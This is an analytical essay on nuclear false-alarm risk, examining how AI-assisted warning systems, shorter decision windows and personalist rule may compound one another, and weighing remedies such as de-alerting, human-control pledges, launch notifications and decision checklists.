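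The most dangerous nuclear crisis so far, the Cuban Missile Crisis, is hard to blame on personalist rule. It involved an elected American president and Khrushchev, whom Way and Weeks do not count as a personalist leader. There have been too few such crises for this to prove much, but it shows that a leader can gamble with nuclear weapons even when his colleagues are able to remove him, as Khrushchev's did two years later.

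Dictators' desire to survive also makes disarmament harder. The Wilson Center points out that Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both ended their nuclear programmes and later lost their regimes and their lives. A ruler who studies their fate has good reason to keep his weapons and no obvious reason to use them, unless he thinks he is about to be overthrown anyway. The illustrative calculation about defeat applies to that situation, which neither Mao in 1969 nor Putin in 2022 faced. Their restraint is reassuring about most crises, but it is little evidence of how a dictator who expects to be overthrown would act.

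Elected leaders make some of the same mistakes. McDermott describes how President Jimmy Carter, while planning the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, became so frustrated with his secretary of state's objections that he held the decisive meetings when the secretary could not attend. In October 1969, the month China's forces went on alert, Nixon raised the readiness of American nuclear forces without the knowledge of Congress or the public, to make Soviet leaders think he might do something reckless about Vietnam.

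Defenders of democratic institutions can reply that elected leaders usually suffer politically for such mistakes. Carter's secretary of state resigned over the rescue mission, and Carter lost the next election. But elections, courts and legislatures work over months or years, so they have little power over a president in the minutes after a missile warning, when he is as free to order a launch as Kim is. Any remaining difference between the two leaders then depends on whom each has chosen as advisers, and whether those advisers dare to tell him that the warning may be false.

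## How the factors strengthen or offset one another

A false warning can start a nuclear war only if it reaches a leader, nobody disproves it in time, and the leader then orders a launch. AI, faster missiles, misjudgment and personalist rule each affect at least one of these steps. Multiplying the steps gives a rough yearly risk of war from false alarms:

yearly risk = alarms that reach the leader × share unresolved at the deadline × chance of a launch order

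Suppose, for illustration, that two alarms a year reach the leader and that checking one takes three minutes on average. Then 3.6 per cent of alarms are still unresolved at the deadline if the leader has ten minutes to decide, and 19 per cent if the leader has five. The table gives the yearly risk for a cautious leader, who would launch on 1 per cent of unresolved alarms, and for a reckless one, who would launch on 5 per cent.

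| | Cautious leader | Reckless leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten minutes to decide** | 0.07% | 0.36% |
| **Five minutes to decide** | 0.38% | 1.9% |

The risk starts at 0.07 per cent. Halving the decision time adds about 0.3 percentage points, and so does replacing the cautious leader with the reckless one. Making both changes adds about 1.8 points, three times the sum of their separate effects.

Any two factors that raise different terms in the same chain will compound in this way because the terms are multiplied, so the compounding is not evidence for McDermott's claim. Her claim depends on whether the real factors affect different steps and whether a change in one leaves the others unchanged.

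### Offsets and correlations

AI could cancel the effect of a shorter window. If it cut the average check from three minutes to one and a half, the share of alarms unresolved after five minutes would return to 3.6 per cent, because that share depends only on the ratio of the window to the average check time. The cautious leader's risk would fall from 0.38 back to 0.07 per cent.

If the leader still had ten minutes, the same software would cut the share of alarms left unresolved to 0.13 per cent, about one twenty-eighth of its original level. But people might also be more likely to believe an alarm that good software had failed to dismiss. With ten minutes to decide, that effect would cancel the gain only if it made a launch after an unresolved alarm 28 times as likely. With five minutes, the software only returns the share to its original level, so even a small increase in people's willingness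 to believe these alarms would leave the country worse off than it was with slower missiles and no AI.

The model also treats its terms as independent, but they probably rise together. Suppose one alarm in ten comes during a crisis, when 19 per cent of alarms stay unresolved and the leader would launch on 9.1 per cent of those. In calm times the figures are 1.9 and 0.1 per cent. The averages over all alarms are still 3.6 and 1 per cent, and multiplying them gives a yearly risk of 0.07 per cent. The yearly risk in this example is actually 0.35 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from alarms during crises.

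A personalist ruler could raise all three terms by provoking more crises, appointing worse warning officers and being readier to launch. If he doubled each term, the risk would be eight times as high. Kempkey and colleagues left interactions out of their models of AI and war. They note that this can make the estimated total too low if dangers reinforce one another, or too high if analysts count a shared cause more than once.

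### Short windows, false alarms and trust in machines

A short decision window makes false alarms more dangerous in any country that plans to launch before an incoming attack lands. This is the best established of the links between the factors, because a shorter deadline necessarily leaves less time to check an alarm. On 3 June 1980, NORAD took about three minutes to report that no sensor had detected an attack, and 29 minutes to formally answer that there was no attack. A five-minute window would have left time for the report but not for the formal answer.

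The size of the effect is much less certain. The link hardly exists for Britain, which can wait for days, and it was weak for the Soviet Union if its leaders really planned to wait for explosions on their own soil. No known alarm has lasted longer than the time available to decide and left a leader to choose whether to launch. The link has been shown in principle for countries that would launch on warning, but nobody has measured how much it adds to the risk of war.

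Short decision times may also make people rely more on machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that other technologies also speed up war, but that AI adds the temptation to hand one's judgment to software. An officer with ten minutes can check a classifier's output against the sensor reports, while one with two minutes can do little more than accept or reject it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Reading it all could use up the minutes that faster analysis had saved.

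The Patriot shootings of 2003 are the closest real case, but they had several causes, so nobody can tell how much the lack of time mattered. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students with and without a computer aid but did not vary how much time they had. A proper test would vary both the aid and the time, and would also check whether a deadline changes the machine's advice, as one may have for GPT-5.2 in Payne's games.

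The link between short decision times and reliance on machines is therefore plausible but has not been shown. Faster analysis could instead give leaders more time to think, as Horowitz suggests. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, however, tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making will probably make inadvertent escalation more likely. It acknowledges that the debate is still largely theoretical and speculative, since nobody has seen AI affect a real nuclear crisis.

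### Vulnerable weapons and risky automation

A government that thinks AI can find its mobile launchers may adopt launch on warning, which leaves its leaders minutes to decide instead of hours or days. This also endangers the country that built the tracking system, because any missiles launched by mistake would be aimed at it.

China's fear of an American attack on its nuclear forces seems to be driving it towards launch on warning, which is good evidence that such fear can shorten decision times. The evidence that AI causes the fear is weaker, because accurate missiles and interceptors would have worried Beijing even without AI. Governments can also respond to better tracking by building more launchers, using decoys or sending more submarines to sea, none of which reduces the time leaders have to decide.

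The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), calls the idea that a state must "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a government in a crisis has many choices besides suffering a disarming attack and launching one. Starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most damaging of them. This is a strong objection to the idea that better tracking will drive states to strike first. It is weaker against launch on warning, which a government can adopt in peacetime without intending to start a war. On balance, it is plausible that AI tracking will lead states to adopt postures that let them launch sooner, and the case will become stronger if AI starts to find launchers reliably.

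Horowitz argues that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept software that could be unreliable because it reacts faster, while a more secure state has little to gain from the extra speed. If so, AI that helps one country track a rival's missiles could push the rival to automate its own forces before the software is ready.

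Countries that feel less secure militarily seem more willing to automate their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system, because its leaders feared a strike that would kill them. Russia has developed the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, and Horowitz thinks it leans on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. The United States has many submarines to rely on, and Horowitz thinks its senior officials have sounded far from enthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system.

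Russia and China fit Horowitz's argument less well. Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals, so it has little objective reason to doubt that it could retaliate. Horowitz can reply that his argument depends on confidence rather than the number of warheads, but confidence is hard to measure except through the behaviour it is meant to explain. China worries about its forces, yet Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. That promise required little of China, and nobody can check it. The argument is plausible but rests on a handful of cases, and Horowitz himself calls it an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

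Horowitz notes that submarine tracking would become a greater threat if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assume. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for machines to be able to do research in mathematics, but it took fewer than ten. Batteries and underwater communications have not advanced as quickly, however, and hunting submarines depends on them as much as on software.

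### Would a dictator trust a machine?

A personalist ruler has reasons both to want automation and to fear it. Horowitz, writing about autocracies in general, starts from their distrust of their own soldiers. A pilot can turn his aircraft against the regime, but a few loyalists in a command post could operate a squadron of drones. In the nuclear forces, the ruler may worry that officers who secretly oppose him would refuse to launch, and automation would reduce the number of people who could disobey.

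On the other hand, personalist rulers like to control force themselves, and a machine that could launch without them would take away some of that control. A single automated system would also undo the balance between the rival security forces that protect them. Whoever controlled or hacked the software could threaten the ruler as much as any general could.

These motives conflict less if one distinguishes between two kinds of automation. Software that carries out the ruler's order increases his power by removing officers who might refuse, whereas software that decides when to launch gives some of his power to its designers. A personalist ruler should therefore favour the first kind and resist the second, except as insurance against his own death. North Korea's 2022 law fits this pattern, since it reserves the "automatic" strike for an attack that endangers the command system.

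If this reasoning is right, automation under a dictator would mainly remove the people who could stop a mistaken order. That would raise the last term in the model even if the software never made an error. McDermott fears that such rulers may also lack advisers who understand the technology. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the roundtable's introduction, suggests that an overconfident ruler who acquired AI while people still expected too much of it could be especially dangerous.

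All this is speculative, because no one has shown that personalist regimes automate their nuclear forces more than other regimes do. The secrecy of Russia, China and North Korea makes it hard to find out. Perimeter isn't evidence of such a pattern, because the Soviet leadership was collective when it built the system.

### Dictators and deadlines

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott argues that personalist leaders deliberate less than others and that time pressure makes everyone deliberate less. If a deadline is too short for anyone to deliberate, a constrained leader loses this advantage over a personalist one. The two factors together would then raise the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects.

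Suppose, in the model, that a leader with effective checks would launch on 1 per cent of unresolved alarms and a personalist leader on 5 per cent. If the checks fail under a short deadline, the constrained leader's rate would also rise from 1 to 5 per cent.

| | Ten minutes | Five minutes, checks still work | Five minutes, checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained leader** | 0.07% | 0.38% | 1.9% |
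| **Personalist leader** | 0.36% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

If the checks on an elected leader still work when there are only five minutes to decide, having a personalist leader instead adds about 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with 0.3 points when there are ten minutes. If the checks fail at five minutes, an elected leader is just as dangerous, so having a personalist leader adds no risk.

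Many checks on a leader would probably fail, since no court or legislature can act within minutes. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, most participants launched, although none was a dictator. McDermott has the same worry about an elected leader. During the war with Iran, she and Slovic warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the president had many of the psychological traits that might lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. If that is right, a president's sole authority to launch may matter more in the last minutes than the type of regime.

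Advisers have much more influence when there is time to argue. The Carnegie Endowment quotes an account of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which "hawks" wanted whatever was most likely to force the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, and "doves" wanted whatever carried the least risk of nuclear catastrophe. Kennedy had nearly two weeks to hear both sides. That time would have been of little use to a ruler whose officials all agreed with him, and a president with only seven minutes could hardly have held the debate at all.

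Some checks help even when decision time is short, because they determine beforehand who takes part in the call and what they dare to say. Warning officers stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because they could report that their equipment was wrong without fearing for their lives. In a regime that punishes bad news, the same officers might pass the alarm upwards and let someone else take responsibility. Officers outside democracies sometimes report such errors too, as Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983 when he reported that an alarm was false.

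Comparing countries can't settle how these factors affect one another either, because there are too few cases. Only the United States, Russia and China are known to have the option of launching on warning or to be building it. None of them has launched on warning, and researchers dispute whether China is personalist.

Personalist rule plausibly makes a crisis more dangerous over days or weeks, and Weeks's finding that personalist rulers start more disputes suggests that they would face more alarms in crises. The claim that they would do worse than other leaders in the last few minutes before a deadline remains speculative, and the difference could be close to zero. The strongest version of McDermott's argument may therefore be one she does not emphasise, which is that personalist rule does most of its harm before those last minutes, by bringing a country into more crises with worse information,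 and that there is then no time to undo the harm.

### Politics before technology

Kroenig thinks the debate gives technology too much weight. He argues that states use new weapons to pursue aims they already had, so what matters is who gets them. In his view, the United States and its allies would use an advantage to defend the existing order, while Russia and China might use one to attack a neighbour, which could lead to a nuclear crisis. He cites a dataset in which the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents.

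Kroenig also disputes the idea that an even balance keeps the peace. According to the bargaining theory of war, evenly matched rivals are more likely to fight because each can believe that it would win. He concludes that clear nuclear superiority may be more stable than parity, which is nearly the opposite of Schelling's view. But most of the wars behind such theories were conventional, and a weaker nuclear state can prepare its missiles to launch more quickly, an option that a weaker conventional army lacks.

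Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a technological advantage to attack Russia or China. He may be right, but the main weakness in his argument is that it also depends on China's leaders believing this, and China's movement towards launch on warning suggests that they don't. A weapon can give a rival less time to decide even if its owner has only defensive aims.

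The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). The paper largely casts doubt on the idea that technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that states could otherwise have avoided. She thinks technology is more often an intervening variable, meaning that another cause takes effect through it. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* applies her argument to India and Pakistan and explains that technology may be necessary for escalation in some cases but is not enough to cause it by itself.

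Talmadge's finding can be reconciled with compound risk, because if technology does harm only when politics has already created a crisis, then the two interact. Her finding does count against the idea that faster missiles or better software will start a war between countries that have no dispute. In the model, politics determines how many alarms arrive in a crisis, and technology and leadership affect what happens to them.

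More seriously, the model covers only wars that begin with a false alarm. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists several reasons why a leader might deliberately use nuclear weapons first, such as to save his regime, to force an enemy to give in or to protect forces he fears losing. He also reports that in 2022 American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The danger that autumn came from a war that a personalist leader had started and was losing, and did not depend on hypersonic missiles, AI or a seven-minute deadline. Bunn considers preventing crises the key step in reducing nuclear risk, which agrees with Kroenig's emphasis on politics, though not with his remedies.

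### Could the defender gain more?

New technology might also make nuclear forces safer from attack. The roundtable's introduction is pessimistic overall, but it describes how defenders could interfere with an attacker's surveillance. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters dazzled surveillance cameras with lasers and used masks and umbrellas to defeat facial recognition. A military could hide mobile launchers in similar ways, at least well enough to make an attacker doubt that a first strike would succeed.

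Satellites can help too. Large numbers of small ones would be harder to disable than a few big ones, and new sensors could detect missiles approaching from unexpected directions, such as over the South Pole. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* describes how satellite images can show whether Russia's nuclear threats match what its forces are doing. If no warheads are leaving storage, a government has less reason to think an attack is near and will interpret the next alarm more calmly. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that some new technologies may strengthen defences or reduce the fear that rivals' weapons cause. She thinks this is more likely if arms control limits the qualities of weapons as well as their number.

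These benefits have drawbacks that their supporters tend to understate. A satellite that can confirm no warheads have moved can also show an attacker where the launchers are. A military that learns to feed false data to its enemy's tracking software could also disrupt the enemy's warning system, either by mistake or during a wider cyberattack. The technique might then protect second-strike forces but also cause false alarms, so whether it made war less likely would depend on how well the enemy's tracking and warning systems were separated.

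### What the forecasters expect

Nobody can observe the yearly risk of nuclear war, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among specialists, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent in a separate sample of the American public. The specialists disagreed widely. A quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 18.5 per cent or more.

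The survey also asked how likely certain events were before 2030, and how each would change the forecast for 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Specialists: probability | Specialists: change in risk | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | × 4 | 0.5% | × 6.7 |
| Launch in the mistaken belief of being under attack | 1.3% | × 3 | 0.1% | × 3 |
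| Fighting between Russia and the United States that kills 500 | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |

The three-term model estimates the chance that a country will launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The specialists' answers imply a chance of roughly 0.2 per cent a year for the whole world, and the superforecasters' about 0.02 per cent. Both are far below the median of 0.9 per cent that Barrett and colleagues calculated for the United States and Russia alone. The specialists thought a mistaken launch about as likely as a deliberate attack, while the superforecasters thought it only a fifth as likely. If the superforecasters are right, there is less reason to worry about short decision times and more reason to worry about wars like the one in Ukraine.

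None of these forecasts isolates the effect of AI, fast missiles or personalist rule, but a few come close. The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is surprising because so much of the theory depends on those submarines. Participants may have doubted that detection would improve enough to matter. The median specialist thought a policy of assessing the risks of AI would cut the danger by 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the median superforecaster.

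The median specialist estimated that ending the American president's sole authority to launch would cut the risk by 10 per cent, while the median superforecaster estimated 3 per cent. Some participants thought it would raise the risk by slowing decisions in a crisis and making American threats less credible. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which describes a later presentation of the survey, lists this change among the widely discussed ideas that participants considered relatively less important. These results are mild evidence against the view that checks on a leader matter greatly in the last minutes, but they concern only the United States, which elects its leaders.

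The survey contains one indirect test of whether risks compound. Williams and colleagues asked how much six policies would reduce the risk, first separately and then together. The median specialist's separate reductions add up to 94 per cent, but the median reduction for the whole package was 50 per cent. A gap like this would be expected if several policies could each prevent the same war. For example, either a better safety review or a reliable link between leaders could stop a false alarm from ending in a launch. Compound risks would produce the same pattern, because removing any one of them could prevent a war that requires several. The superforecasters' separate reductions add up to 43 per cent, and their reduction for the package was 42 per cent, which suggests almost no overlap.

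The specialists' answers suggest compounding, but the superforecasters' answers do not. This result is fragile because the medians for different questions come from different people, and many participants may have chosen 50 per cent because it is a round number. The policies also differ from the risk factors. Testing McDermott's claim would require a survey in which participants were asked about short warning times and personalist rule separately and then together.

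Such a survey might still not settle the argument. In an earlier tournament on threats to humanity, specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are based largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

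The 2024 forecasts are also becoming dated. Since they were made, New START has expired, India and Pakistan have attacked each other's territory with missiles and aircraft, and France has announced a larger arsenal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Participants who worried about nuclear war in 2024 often cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technologies and weaker arms control, so many of them would probably give higher estimates today.

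## Measures that would separate the factors

The three-term model of war by false alarm multiplies the number of alarms that reach a leader, the share still unresolved at the deadline, and the chance that he orders a launch. Halving any one of these halves the risk if the other two stay the same, so a government doesn't have to settle which factor matters most before it acts.

### More time

If a government planned to retaliate only after warheads landed, its officers could keep checking a reported attack until the expected time of impact. For intercontinental missiles, that would be within about half an hour. If no warheads landed, the government would know the alarm was false.

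A government can reduce its reliance on rapid launch by changing its war plans or by altering its missiles so that nobody can fire them quickly. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to give launching under attack a smaller role in its planning, but he kept the option. Changing plans costs almost nothing, but rivals can't see the change and a later president can reverse it. Taking missiles off alert, for example by removing their warheads, is easier to see. In 1991 George H. W. Bush took the country's bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced the same for about 500 Soviet missiles. George W. Bush and Obama both criticised the high alert of American missiles while running for president, but kept the missiles on high alert once in office.

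Defenders of high alert argue that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis worse, because each side would want to restore its missiles before the other did, and restoring them would look like preparation for an attack. This is a good argument against disabling every weapon. It is weaker against disabling silo missiles while submarines stay ready, because the side that restored its missiles first would gain little.

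Retiring silo missiles would remove the weapons that create the American deadline for launching on warning. France retired its own in 1996 and now relies on submarines and aircraft. The United States is instead developing a new silo missile, the Sentinel, and in 2024 the Pentagon continued the programme although its estimated cost had risen to about $141 billion. Supporters say the silos act as a "sponge", because an enemy would need hundreds of warheads to destroy them. Without the silos, an enemy could destroy most of the forces that were not at sea by hitting a handful of bases. But an attack on the silos would use up those warheads whether or not the missiles had already been launched, so this argument supports keeping the silos more than it supports launching on warning.

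None of these steps gives Russian or Chinese leaders more time, and a missile they launched by mistake would probably be aimed at the United States. Keeping missile submarines away from a rival's coast would give those leaders more time. Barrett and colleagues' model suggests that this could greatly reduce the risk, but a navy can hardly prove where its submarines are without making them easier to find.

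Launch notifications make an alarm easier to dismiss. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving this notice. Russia and China have had a similar agreement since 2009. The United States and China have no such agreement, although China gave Washington some notice of a missile test over the Pacific in 2024.

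India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by accident in 2022. Bloomberg reported that India did not use the military hotline to explain that launch. A launch notice must also reach radar operators, and Norway's apparently did not in 1995. In 1998 the American and Russian presidents agreed to share warning data. They later chose Moscow as the site for a joint centre, but it never opened.

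### Human control

Governments have said several times since 2022 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but they have not meant the same thing by it.

| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
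| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions | The whole system of command, control and communications |
| December 2026 | Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons | The weapons of all nuclear-armed states |

The 2022 promise covers actions that inform a decision, so it should apply to missile warnings and advice as well as the launch order. Biden and Xi promised less, since the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* mentions only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Either country could let software determine whether an attack was under way and still keep their promise, provided a person gave the order.

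Their understanding was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still considers it helpful, because it eased fears that major powers might automate launch decisions and showed that they could agree on the subject. Donald Trump and Xi have added little to it. China raised cooperation on AI in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reported in May 2026 that no further talks had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI only lightly in Beijing that month, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned it.

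The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that could "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The UN record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

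*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, sets out their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The three Western powers said the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to command systems, and China argued similarly. Pakistan complained that the text left out dangers outside the command system. The Western votes are hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise, which was nearly as broad. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones.

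At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Meanwhile, militaries are using more AI in work that these promises barely cover. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, including interpreting vast amounts of data. AI in conventional forces can also shorten the time for nuclear decisions, as SIPRI warns, and a promise about nuclear command does not prevent that.

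### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Suppose an officer who checked every alarm independently would catch 95 of 100 false ones. If he accepted alarms unchecked 65 per cent of the time, the rate at which students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study followed wrong advice, he would catch only about 33. A government could truthfully say that a human had approved every warning he passed on, even though he had missed most of the false ones.

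Messmer mentions reports that Israeli operators lacked the time to verify targets recommended by Lavender, an AI system that reportedly had a high error rate. Operators in that position have legal authority but no practical way to use it. An effective check on a nuclear warning would need enough time, sensor data that the warning software had not processed, and an officer who could reject the warning without fearing for his job. RSIS notes that governments have not yet defined human control or what counts as oversight. They could start with those three conditions and test them by putting false alarms into exercises without telling the operators.

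*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends training everyone who uses AI systems, including senior officials, in what the software can and can't do. Horowitz expects this to reduce automation bias, but it won't help an officer who has only seconds to decide.

### Fewer surprises

Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set signals and rules for American and Soviet naval ships operating close together. He says that agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, but only mildly. Under the new agreement, governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify rivals when one malfunctions. If a drone strayed over a missile base, the government that deployed it would have an established way to tell its rival that the flight was unintended.

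An agreement on autonomous systems would be hard to verify. Observers can't see how much autonomy a drone has, or whether a software fault or an order sent it off course, in the way that a captain can see another ship turn towards him. Horowitz therefore expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Governments may also hesitate to share details that could reveal what their systems can do or help a rival improve its own. Horowitz thinks they might more easily exchange technology that improves safety without improving performance. His example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without a code, but he says the AI equivalent is unclear.

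The Geneva talks of November 2026 dealt with autonomous weapons more broadly. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for action at the United Nations, but the Geneva forum decides by consensus, so any country can stop an agreement.

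Even a strong accord would probably not cover a nuclear-armed torpedo like Poseidon, because the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons. The accord could still reduce nuclear risk indirectly. For example, if it required a person to approve each target, that person might notice that a command post on the list also served nuclear missiles.

### Better decisions

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott proposes checklists that guide how a leader decides without dictating the decision. Before authorising a launch, the leader would have to answer questions such as "What are your critical values?" and consider other explanations for an attack warning. Leaders and advisers would practise using the checklists beforehand, perhaps in simulations run with AI, so that following them under stress took less effort.

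McDermott supports the idea by claiming that checklists in hospitals saved more than 100,000 lives a year. The campaign behind that figure also introduced other measures, such as emergency teams for patients who were getting worse. Evidence on surgical checklists alone is mixed. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals that adopted one. But David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that deaths did not fall significantly after hospitals across Ontario introduced them, possibly because some staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. A president could also treat the questions as a formality.

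A checklist can also make matters worse, as the American ones may have done on 3 June 1980 because they had no step for doubting the warning data on the screen. A better checklist would include that step and, like the fuller menu in Weiner's experiment, state that the president may decline to launch. It would also have to be short, because five questions at 30 seconds each would take up more than a third of a seven-minute deliberation.

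Other proposals would require a second official's consent. The political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary and the attorney general should have to certify an American order to use nuclear weapons first. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which Congress has never passed, would instead forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike.

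Limiting these rules to first use answers the objection that consent takes too long, because a president considering a first strike usually has more than seven minutes. But under the bill's original 2016 version, a president who believed a false alarm could still have acted alone, because the bill did not apply once the president had determined that an enemy had launched first.

Requiring a second official's consent for every launch would close that gap but might block a proper order. If nobody could reach that official in one case out of 20, one proper order in 20 would fail unless others could stand in. Opponents also fear that the rule might make a rival doubt American threats.

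The benefit of requiring a second official's agreement depends on how independent that official is of the president. Suppose a president would wrongly order a launch on 5 per cent of unresolved alarms. An independent-minded official who agreed to one in five of those orders would reduce the rate of wrongful launches to 1 per cent. An official chosen for loyalty who agreed to nine in ten would reduce it only to 4.5 per cent.

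### Would a personalist ruler agree?

McDermott thinks that autocratic leaders need such procedures most, but that personalist leaders are "least likely to devote time" to them. However, she suggests that such a ruler might accept a checklist, since it would help him decide without handing the decision to anyone else.

This suggests that personalist rulers are more likely to accept measures that don't reduce their own power. They have little reason to refuse a promise of human control, because they would hold that control themselves. Xi made that promise, and Putin has kept Russia's launch notifications. Locks and codes should appeal to them even more, since these stop officers from firing without permission. They would probably resist requiring a second official's consent or making it safe for officers to contradict them, because both would take power away from them.

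The measures a personalist ruler would accept therefore do little about personalist rule itself, but they could reduce the number of alarms that reach him and give him longer to think. Elected leaders have also resisted giving up power. No American president has given up sole authority to launch, and the United States and North Korea both voted against the UN resolution.

Horowitz warns that countries afraid of losing their leaders in a sudden attack may not agree to ban automatic retaliation, because they may see such retaliation as their best protection. The governments most tempted to automate may therefore be the least willing to promise human control.

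### When one remedy feeds another danger

A leader who fears a sudden attack on his capital can authorise commanders to retaliate if he is killed. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the 1950s. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, it gives a leader less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

Delegating launch authority raises the risk of unauthorised use. If, for illustration, each of 20 commanders independently had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of firing without good reason, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2 per cent a year. Defenders of delegation reply that it can be conditional, as with the letters that British prime ministers write to submarine commanders. A government could also release the codes only in a crisis. That would make peacetime safer, but commanders would receive the codes when they were most likely to believe a false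 report. A clear line of successors, each able to give orders only if those above him were dead, would keep authority in one person's hands, but during an attack people might not know who was still alive.

Missile defence raises a similar problem between countries. If the planned American shield, Golden Dome, could stop 25 warheads, it would make little difference to an attack with 600, about the size of China's whole arsenal. But if an American first strike had left China with 30, only five would get through. A shield too weak to stop a full attack could therefore stop most of a weakened retaliation, which gives China reason to launch sooner, build more missiles or develop weapons that evade interceptors.

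In CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), Tom Karako quotes a joint statement in which Russia and China call Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". He replies that a shield against every missile is impossible and that the real system will be limited. Kari Bingen argues that the system would remove an enemy's option of threatening a small strike, because the enemy would have to launch hundreds of warheads to be sure of success. Heather Williams says she can't judge its effect without more information, but notes that Russia and China have been expanding their forces for at least a decade. She adds that Golden Dome might persuade China to discuss its arsenal.

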